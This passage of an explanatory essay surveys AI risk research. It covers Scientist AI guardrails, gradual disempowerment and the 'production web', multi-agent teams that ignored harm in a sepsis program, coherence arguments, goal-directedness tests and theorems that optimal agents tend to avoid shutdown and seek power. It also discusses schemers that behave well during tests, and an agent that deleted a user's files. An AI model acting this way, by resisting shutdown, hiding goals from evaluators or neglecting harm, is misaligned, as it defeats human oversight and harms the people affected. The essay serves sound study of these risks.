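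They think a hidden agenda is unlikely to develop inside the world model, because each extra bit in a theory halves its initial probability. A theory containing an agenda that took only ten extra bits to describe would start out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without it. This argument may overstate how unlikely an agenda is. A model that predicts people must already describe goals and plans, and an agenda that reused those descriptions might need few extra bits.

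A user could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in the kind of loop used for language-model agents and asking it at each step what an agent would do next to achieve some goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users might do this, even by accident. A company that wanted the speed of an agent would have the commercial reasons Branwen describes for building such a loop.

Bengio and colleagues' main defence is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other agents or another copy of itself. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. They hope to build an early version by adapting an existing language model, although only a system trained from scratch would have the full safety benefits of their design. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the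 agent it checks, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets the limit at 1% will lose business to any competitor that allows 5%, so they call for laws and international treaties as well as better technology.

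## The case that people will hand influence to AI

Competition between companies could shift influence to AI even if every system were safe and obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people, and will serve people less well once AI can replace them. On this view, AI systems gain power without seeking it, which is one of the routes Ngo describes.

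### A state that stops needing its citizens

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because institutions can't run without workers, soldiers, customers and readers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. If bad schools and poor health reduce what people earn and spend by 10%, the government loses $8 billion a year, so even a selfish government has a reason to improve schools and health. It also needs people to collect the taxes and police the streets, and those people can refuse orders.

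Now suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that keep their human staff lose business to companies that don't, so most of them automate. The economy grows, and the government raises $190 billion from company profits and $10 billion from people. The same 10% fall in people's earnings and spending costs the government $1 billion, or 0.5% of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this government to rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens.

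The government also automates, because AI costs less than officials do and because rival countries are using it. It replaces soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd with machines that won't refuse. Elections continue, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and the laws may become too complicated for ministers or voters to understand.

Citizens who have lost their wages could vote for a share of the AI companies' profits. That would keep them fed, but they would depend on the state for income, and the state would have less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

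The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a government that doesn't need people's work will ignore their votes. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work and don't serve in the army. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. But Norway's government still relies on Norwegian officials and soldiers, and workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. These examples show that a state can look after people whose work it doesn't need as long as it needs other people who care about them, but there is no example of a state that didn't need anyone.

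Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not take their influence back in time, because whoever holds back on AI bears the disadvantage alone. If some countries limit AI and others don't, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones where people have the least say.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a similar story about business. Software firms sell an assistant that advises managers, and it works so well that managers let it direct their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities. With new factories that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

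Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show in court that consumers are being harmed. In one version of the story, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. People eventually realize that the companies' objectives don't include human welfare, but by then everyone depends on the companies, which go on to use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

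In another version, engineers automate their own jobs before managers automate theirs, and the ending is the same. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Fixing a single company or AI system may therefore change little, so he also recommends reducing the competitive pressure.

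One difficulty is that people own these companies at the start. An AI manager loyal to the shareholders could automate and trade just as fast as any other, and would have no reason to ruin the shareholders' drinking water. Critch answers this by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, which only loosely match what anybody wanted. So his story does involve AI with bad goals, although no system has to plan a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. Loyalty to shareholders wouldn't rule that out, because it protects only shareholders. Companies run by people already pollute rivers when that is cheaper.

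### Results that no member wanted

Critch avoids calling the production web an agent because he thinks the term would cause more confusion than it's worth. Ngo is more willing to apply the word to groups. He sees no reason why his six traits of agency must all occur within one neural network, so a group of specialized systems could be much more agentic than any of its members. He thinks this is more likely if the members were trained to cooperate, and that competition among them would make the group less coherent.

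So far, experiments have shown only that a team of AI agents can produce results that one agent working alone would have avoided. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one aim for the other.

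Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task don't reliably predict how its teams will do on another.

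Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as somebody else's. Across all models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but only 4 points better after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained the gap on the news task less well.

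The team seems to have neglected safety rather than pursued savings, although someone who judged it only by its behaviour might conclude that it cared more about money than a single agent did. One way to check would be to make treatment cheaper than discharge, because a team pursuing savings should then treat nearly everyone.

The remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one programmer to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. But appointing someone responsible for the whole system requires authority over every agent, which nobody would have in a market of competing companies.

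Nobody has it when the agents work for different people, either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with teams in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%, even though the team's agents could message each other. Agents in larger teams were also more likely to be idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did something, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

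In another setting, the users' agents filled a shared food order or booked a place to stay, and one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with Opus 5 and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the orders were correct, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

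*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it without AI gaining it. The user who didn't get the right meal is a trivial example, because no agent gained anything from the mistake. This kind of failure is also a reason to doubt that a production web is close, since companies whose agents waste half of a shared budget would do badly in business. But competition would favour companies that fixed such problems, though not necessarily in ways that protect outsiders.

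### What people already let agents do

Personal agents like these already have millions of users. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Muse can connect to a person's email, calendar, payments, health apps, shopping and smart home, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things through the accounts users connect. OpenAI at first offered them only to subscribers paying $100 a month, then extended them in December to those paying $20, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

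So far people have kept a good deal of control over these agents. Muse's users choose which apps it can access and can withdraw that access at any time. Muse asks before sending an email or completing a purchase, though Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* notes that it does some "low-risk" tasks without asking. Only about a quarter of the people who set it up use it every day, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Meta's earnings call.

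Approving a purchase gives users only limited control, though. If Muse looks through 200 hotels and proposes one, the user can say no, but Muse has already rejected the other 199. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This would give Meta a financial interest in choices that users think of as their own.

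### Slow adoption and human choice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt much more slowly than laboratories invent. Factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive with electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous, citing, for example, a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

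Ten million sign-ups in six weeks is much faster than the spread of electric motors, but signing up for an assistant is easier than reorganizing a factory around one. Other businesses can also slow adoption. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. It also mentions a Meta employee, Summer Yue, whose agent deleted files from her computer, the kind of experience that gives people a reason to be careful.

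Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies equally well over five years or 40. The more important disagreement is about whether people will choose to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will want to control their AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This is a good reason to expect companies to control their AI, but a company can control its AI perfectly and still not need its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human jobs to increasingly involve directing and supervising AI. If they are right, institutions will still need many people.

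That depends on how good AI becomes at supervising. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The assumption has held so far. If progress stopped while AI still needed many human supervisors, the tax-funded state would still need its citizens.

Another reply is that as AI keeps improving, its advice will improve too. If AI systems are honest and do what people ask, a voter could ask one whether a proposed law would leave her powerless in 20 years. The AI could explain laws that are too complicated for her to read, and warn her if the government was becoming less dependent on its citizens. This is a serious problem for any account in which people lose their influence because they don't notice what is happening.

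Good AI advice is less of a problem for the argument that competition will push people to hand influence to AI. A factory owner may believe his AI adviser's warning that automation will eventually leave people without influence, and still automate because his rivals are doing so. Good advisers could also help with this by working out an agreement that all the rivals would accept and checking that they kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But an adviser has to be loyal to the person it advises, which is harder to count on when its maker is also paid by the other side. People also need some way to act on a warning, and they have the most leverage while governments still need their taxes and companies still need their work.

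## Do training and growing ability make AI more goal-directed?

Whether Carlsmith or Drexler is closer to the truth depends partly on where an AI system's goals come from. Some researchers think goals arise from intelligence itself, because an intelligent agent would stop acting on contradictory preferences.

### The money pump

Suppose the vending agent has $500 and a crate of crisps. Its preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's driver: it prefers nuts to crisps, chocolate to nuts, and crisps to chocolate. It will pay $1 to swap a crate for one it prefers. A supplier takes the crisps and $1 for a crate of nuts, then the nuts and $1 for chocolate, then the chocolate and $1 for the original crisps. The agent considers each swap an improvement, yet it now has the same crate of crisps and only $497. After 100 rounds it has $200. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function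 can describe these preferences, because crisps would have to be worth more than chocolate, chocolate more than nuts, and nuts more than crisps.

The same thing can happen with exchange rates. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples for nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, but the second makes sense only if it is worth at most two, and the third only if it is worth at most three.

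Coherence arguments generalize from such cases to the claim that an agent that never loses out in this way must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. Since a very intelligent agent would presumably avoid these losses, many people inferred that it would pursue its goals single-mindedly.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects to this last step. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, as the twitching robot arm showed, so knowing that an AI system maximizes one doesn't tell us whether it wants anything to happen in the world. An agent that swaps crates in circles might simply like that sequence of swaps. Similarly, people who pay to fly to Paris and back end up poorer and where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them. Shah is disputing the inference from intelligence to goals, and he treats the possibility that people will choose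 to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument.

The step before it is also doubtful. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that an agent may lack a preference without being exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg.

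She could still lose the dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But she can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. EJT proves that this rule never forces her to act against her preferences, as long as they aren't circular and she knows in advance which trades she will face. So an agent could avoid this kind of exploitation without maximizing expected utility. It would need to remember what it had turned down, though, which would be hard for an agent like Mona, the café manager that forgot its old orders.

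### Pressure on preferences an agent already has

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer may be able to invent a goal that fits what an agent does, but whether the agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences.

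She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple has a reason to resolve its disagreement and will probably drive off eventually.

In Grace's example, an AI assistant in the second couple's position buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something that seems no better than the $5 membership. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it makes these choices.

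An agent with inconsistent preferences could revise them, its developers could retrain it, or more consistent competitors could drive it out of business. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent could reform itself only if it detected the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to make the problem a priority, treated the loss as a reason to change, and was able to alter its preferences. A language-model agent can write itself a note about a bad deal, but it normally can't retrain the model it runs on. For now, pressure to become more consistent is more likely to come from developers.

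An agent's attempt to repair its preferences can also fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful repairs.

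Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace observes that it hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long. She still expects it to make agents more goal-directed on average, because inconsistency wastes effort. For example, a company that keeps rotating among three chief executives with different plans will get less done than one that keeps the same chief executive.

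This argument is convincing, but it concerns how consistently an agent pursues its goals, not how large those goals are. Grace herself expects reformed agents to resemble their earlier selves, with less internal conflict. A reformed vending agent would stop paying to swap crates in circles. The money pump would not make it start to care about the next century, or give preferences to a system that had none.

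### What training rewards

Training is a more direct source of goals. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, it will finish

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the figure becomes

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

Training that rewards only finished tasks strongly favours agents that check whether they are getting closer to the result and change their approach if they aren't. This is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model suggested that training on varied tasks also favours goal-directed agents, and METR has measured a steep rise in the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

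In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo sees agency as a set of abilities that he expects a system to develop only if training selects for them. He argues that high intelligence alone doesn't produce agency. A model trained to predict text might therefore learn a lot about plans without having any of its own.

This was more reassuring in 2020 than it is now, because developers deliberately train models to act as agents. Ngo does not think training is safe, either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that human-level general AI could learn to act deceptively if developers train it like today's most capable models. Forecasters who expect AI to have goals are also unsure what those goals will be. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about the near future of AI, sets out several competing hypotheses about which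 goals a heavily trained agent would develop.

Both sides expect training on long tasks to produce persistence. They could still disagree about whether persistence would appear without such training and how far it would extend.

### How much of its ability a model uses

Success at a long task is poor evidence of persistence, because a skilled agent can succeed without trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

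GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

The task might be to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A random pair averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model could average 17.2 centimetres by making full use of its ability to measure blocks, but it averages only 16.1. It gains 1.1 centimetres over a random pair out of a possible 2.2, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 by making full use of its ability.

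It is hard to find out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. For the tower task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, and the model could take as many as it liked. Averaging 16 measurements cuts the typical error for an 8-centimetre block from 0.8 to 0.2 centimetres. They then used the model's errors on this simpler test to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured as carefully in the full task.

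There were three other main tasks:

- **Cognitive effort:** the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** it also had to build the towers, one move at a time. Each move had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and a 20% chance of bringing back a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** it had to do all this and measure the blocks too.

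Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks on eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their shortfall on the measuring tasks was small enough that it could have been chance. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but instead built a poor pair of towers. The two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers.

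The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of how often they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. The score was only weakly related to how well the models performed, which is evidence against the idea that goal-directedness simply rises with ability.

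Everitt and colleagues also tested the effect of encouragement on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in one task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model still did far worse than it could have.

The test measures how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a model could score badly because it was pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. People make similar trade-offs when they are tired.

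All eight models are long out of date. The tests took place in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. Agents built since then can run a simulated business for a year, so they would probably stack five blocks with more care. That is a guess, though, and the idle agents in Bottleneck Labs' money-making test are a reason not to take it for granted. Everitt and colleagues thought a reliable measure would need hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

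### A hot mess

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that greater intelligence brings greater consistency. He argues that fears about an AI system turning the world into paperclip factories assume that it will be "supercoherent". People are the most intelligent animals, but he calls them a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives. He asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and people may notice inconsistency more easily in a university than in an ant.

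Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein, who works at Anthropic, is one of them. They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the best price for a can of cola is $2.00. One agent always charges $2.50. Another charges $1.50 half the time and $2.50 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 0.25. The error is all bias for the agent that always overcharges, and all variance for the agent whose prices jump around. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total that comes from variance:

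error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 for the agent that always overcharges and 1 for the other. They reason that an AI system pursuing the wrong goal would fail in the same direction every time, whereas a hot mess would fail differently each time.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. They used a probability-based version of the formula for multiple choice, and for software they recorded which of a program's automated tests each attempt passed.

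As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. This could just mean that hard questions require more reasoning and also lead to more guessing. So Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with attempts that used less. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

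Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned the correct target more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably, so most of their remaining error was variance.

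A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 23%. An agent in the real world often can't do this, because it can't send ten versions of an email and average the results, though it can check a draft before sending it.

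Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Random errors and steady goals

That conclusion doesn't follow from the share of variance alone. Imagine a chess program that plays the best move 99% of the time and a random move otherwise. Nearly all of its error is variance, but its play is still directed at winning. RobertM makes the same objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, using the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. By this measure the model is almost perfectly incoherent, yet it hardly ever goes wrong. Error-incoherence describes how much of a system's error is random, and a system can still pursue a goal steadily if its random failures are rare or it can recover from them.

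RobertM also objects that the study assumes away deceptive schemers, AI systems that hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of a schemer acting on its hidden goal, but one that behaved well during tests to gain more freedom later would answer science questions as well as it could, and its errors would look like those of a system with no hidden goal.

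*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* adds that the experimental results also fit other conclusions, focusing on the comparison between questions that take more and less reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question only partly addresses this. A model may reason for longer on one attempt because it has got stuck, so the length could be a result of confusion rather than its cause. Multiple-choice questions also give a model very little to pursue. Someone who guesses differently each time at a chemistry question may still have wanted the same job for ten years. The software repairs are more relevant because they require a series of actions towards a result.

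Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They think it takes considerable effort to make an AI system optimize one fixed objective, because systems that do so are a vanishingly small share of all possible complex systems. But systems that can write a working program are also a vanishingly small share, and developers build those anyway. The outcome depends on how strongly training pushes systems towards optimizing. Hägele and colleagues believe the targets in their own tasks were well chosen, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, more capable models will make fewer random errors and pursue the wrong target more consistently.

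*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that more capable language models made more consistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The function fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those choices contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which a money pump exploits. This doesn't contradict the hot mess results, because a model, like a person, can have steady preferences and still make erratic mistakes in algebra. But the trend is weak evidence about goals. The models had to pick one of two options, which can produce an apparent preference where there is none. They had also learned from people's writing, so a better model might give more consistent answers because it was better at imitating a consistent person. Choosing an outcome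 on paper also doesn't show that a model would keep working towards it.

A more informative experiment would test whether agents can reach the same outcome by different routes. Researchers could run each model through a simulated vending business 50 times, with different suppliers failing at different points. A goal-directed agent would act differently from run to run, but its final balance would vary less than if it had stuck to one plan. Researchers could also test haggling, pricing and stock-keeping separately to see how much of its ability the agent used when running the business.

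To test whether ability alone is enough to make AI more goal-directed, researchers could compare equally capable models with and without training on long tasks. If both kinds made equally full use of their abilities, that would count heavily against Ngo's view that training has to select for agency. Researchers could also tell the agent halfway through some runs that its balance no longer mattered and that it could stop. If more capable agents were more likely to keep making money anyway, Carlsmith's worry would look much stronger. If they stopped, that would be evidence for Drexler's view that even very capable systems can have bounded goals.

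## Does having goals imply seeking power?

If training gives AI systems goals of their own, then according to Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, most of these systems would have a reason to seek power, whatever their goals are. Several researchers have tried to prove something like this. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Its central idea is that an agent can reach more outcomes if it stays switched on, so more of the possible goals favour staying on.

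### Counting goals

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, so a reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

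A robot in such a world might have a choice of two actions. One switches it off for good. The other takes it into a corridor with doors to a workshop, a library and a garden, and it stays for good in whichever one it enters. These four end states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, in some order. The robot's goal is a high average reward over the very long run, so only the end state matters.

| Off | Workshop | Library | Garden | Best choice |
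|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Switch off |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, enter the workshop |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Stay on, enter the library |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on, enter the garden |

There are 24 ways to distribute the four rewards. The off state gets the reward of 10 in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. The table shows why, using one distribution that favours switching off and the three made by swapping the off state's reward with a room's. Every distribution that favours switching off yields three that favour staying on in this way, and no two yield the same one.

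Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking any reward function, listing every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and counting how many of the resulting functions make each choice the better one. In a world like the robot's, staying on is better under at least as many of these functions as shutting down, whichever rewards we start with. The count gives every shuffle equal weight, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

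The result also depends on how much the robot values future rewards. If γ were 0, only the reward in the next state would matter, and that state is either the off state or the corridor. Shuffling the rewards favours neither, so the advantage of staying on would disappear. The theorem therefore supports the earlier point that agents with short-term goals have less reason to seek power.

### What power means in the theorem

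Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

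Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has switched itself off gets the reward of the off state, which averages 1/2. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three random numbers averages 3/4, so the corridor has more power. With n rooms, its power would be n/(n + 1).

The option that gives an agent the most power isn't always the best one for most goals. Suppose an agent can settle in any of three places. Going north takes it to the first, from which it can still go on to either of the others. Going north-east lets it reach the other two directly but rules out the first. Going north gives it more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but if each place is equally likely to be the best, going north is a detour for two of the three. Turner and colleagues use a case with these same numbers to show that their result isn't true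 by definition.

Researchers have proved that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, but have only conjectured that very patient ones would also gather resources at other agents' expense. They caution that this doesn't prove that real superintelligent agents would seek power.

### Agents that are not perfect

Real agents rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that they can still tend to seek power. It is enough that an agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has its own n counterparts that lead to staying on, then the settings that lead to staying on outnumber those that lead to shutdown by at least n to 1. The robot's three-to-one majority is an example.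 The result doesn't apply to an agent that switches itself off whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early learning algorithm from DeepMind, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could train it to fetch a sword from another room. A better explorer could learn to fetch the sword if doing so earned more reward than taking the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In 2022, they thought trained agents failed to resist shutdown only because they lacked the skill.

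In the same game, the result depends on whether we shuffle rewards among outcomes or among moves. Suppose four of the player's five opening moves are fatal. If we shuffle rewards among outcomes, most shuffles favour the safe move, because a living player can reach far more outcomes than a dead one. If we shuffle rewards among the moves themselves, at least four in five shuffles favour a fatal move. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that care only about their moves as less worrying, but also less useful.

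Developers don't pick an agent's goal at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering only goals that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was consistent with either wanting the coin or wanting to reach the end.

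They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so a goal still fits the training if these rewards are shuffled. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. If there are n such states and the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. For n = 3, this is again three quarters.

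To predict what a trained agent will do, Krakovna and Kramar also have to assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit. CoinRun itself is evidence against this. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and pursued the wrong goal, running to the end of the level. An agent with random preferences among the new states would have had no particular reason to do this.

### A universe of resources

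In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a separate model about resources rather than shutdown, which Thorstad (2024) explains in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the model, the universe consists of regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the state of each one. It can spend resources in a region and sometimes get back more than it spent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever this brings a net gain that is useful elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still strip it when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

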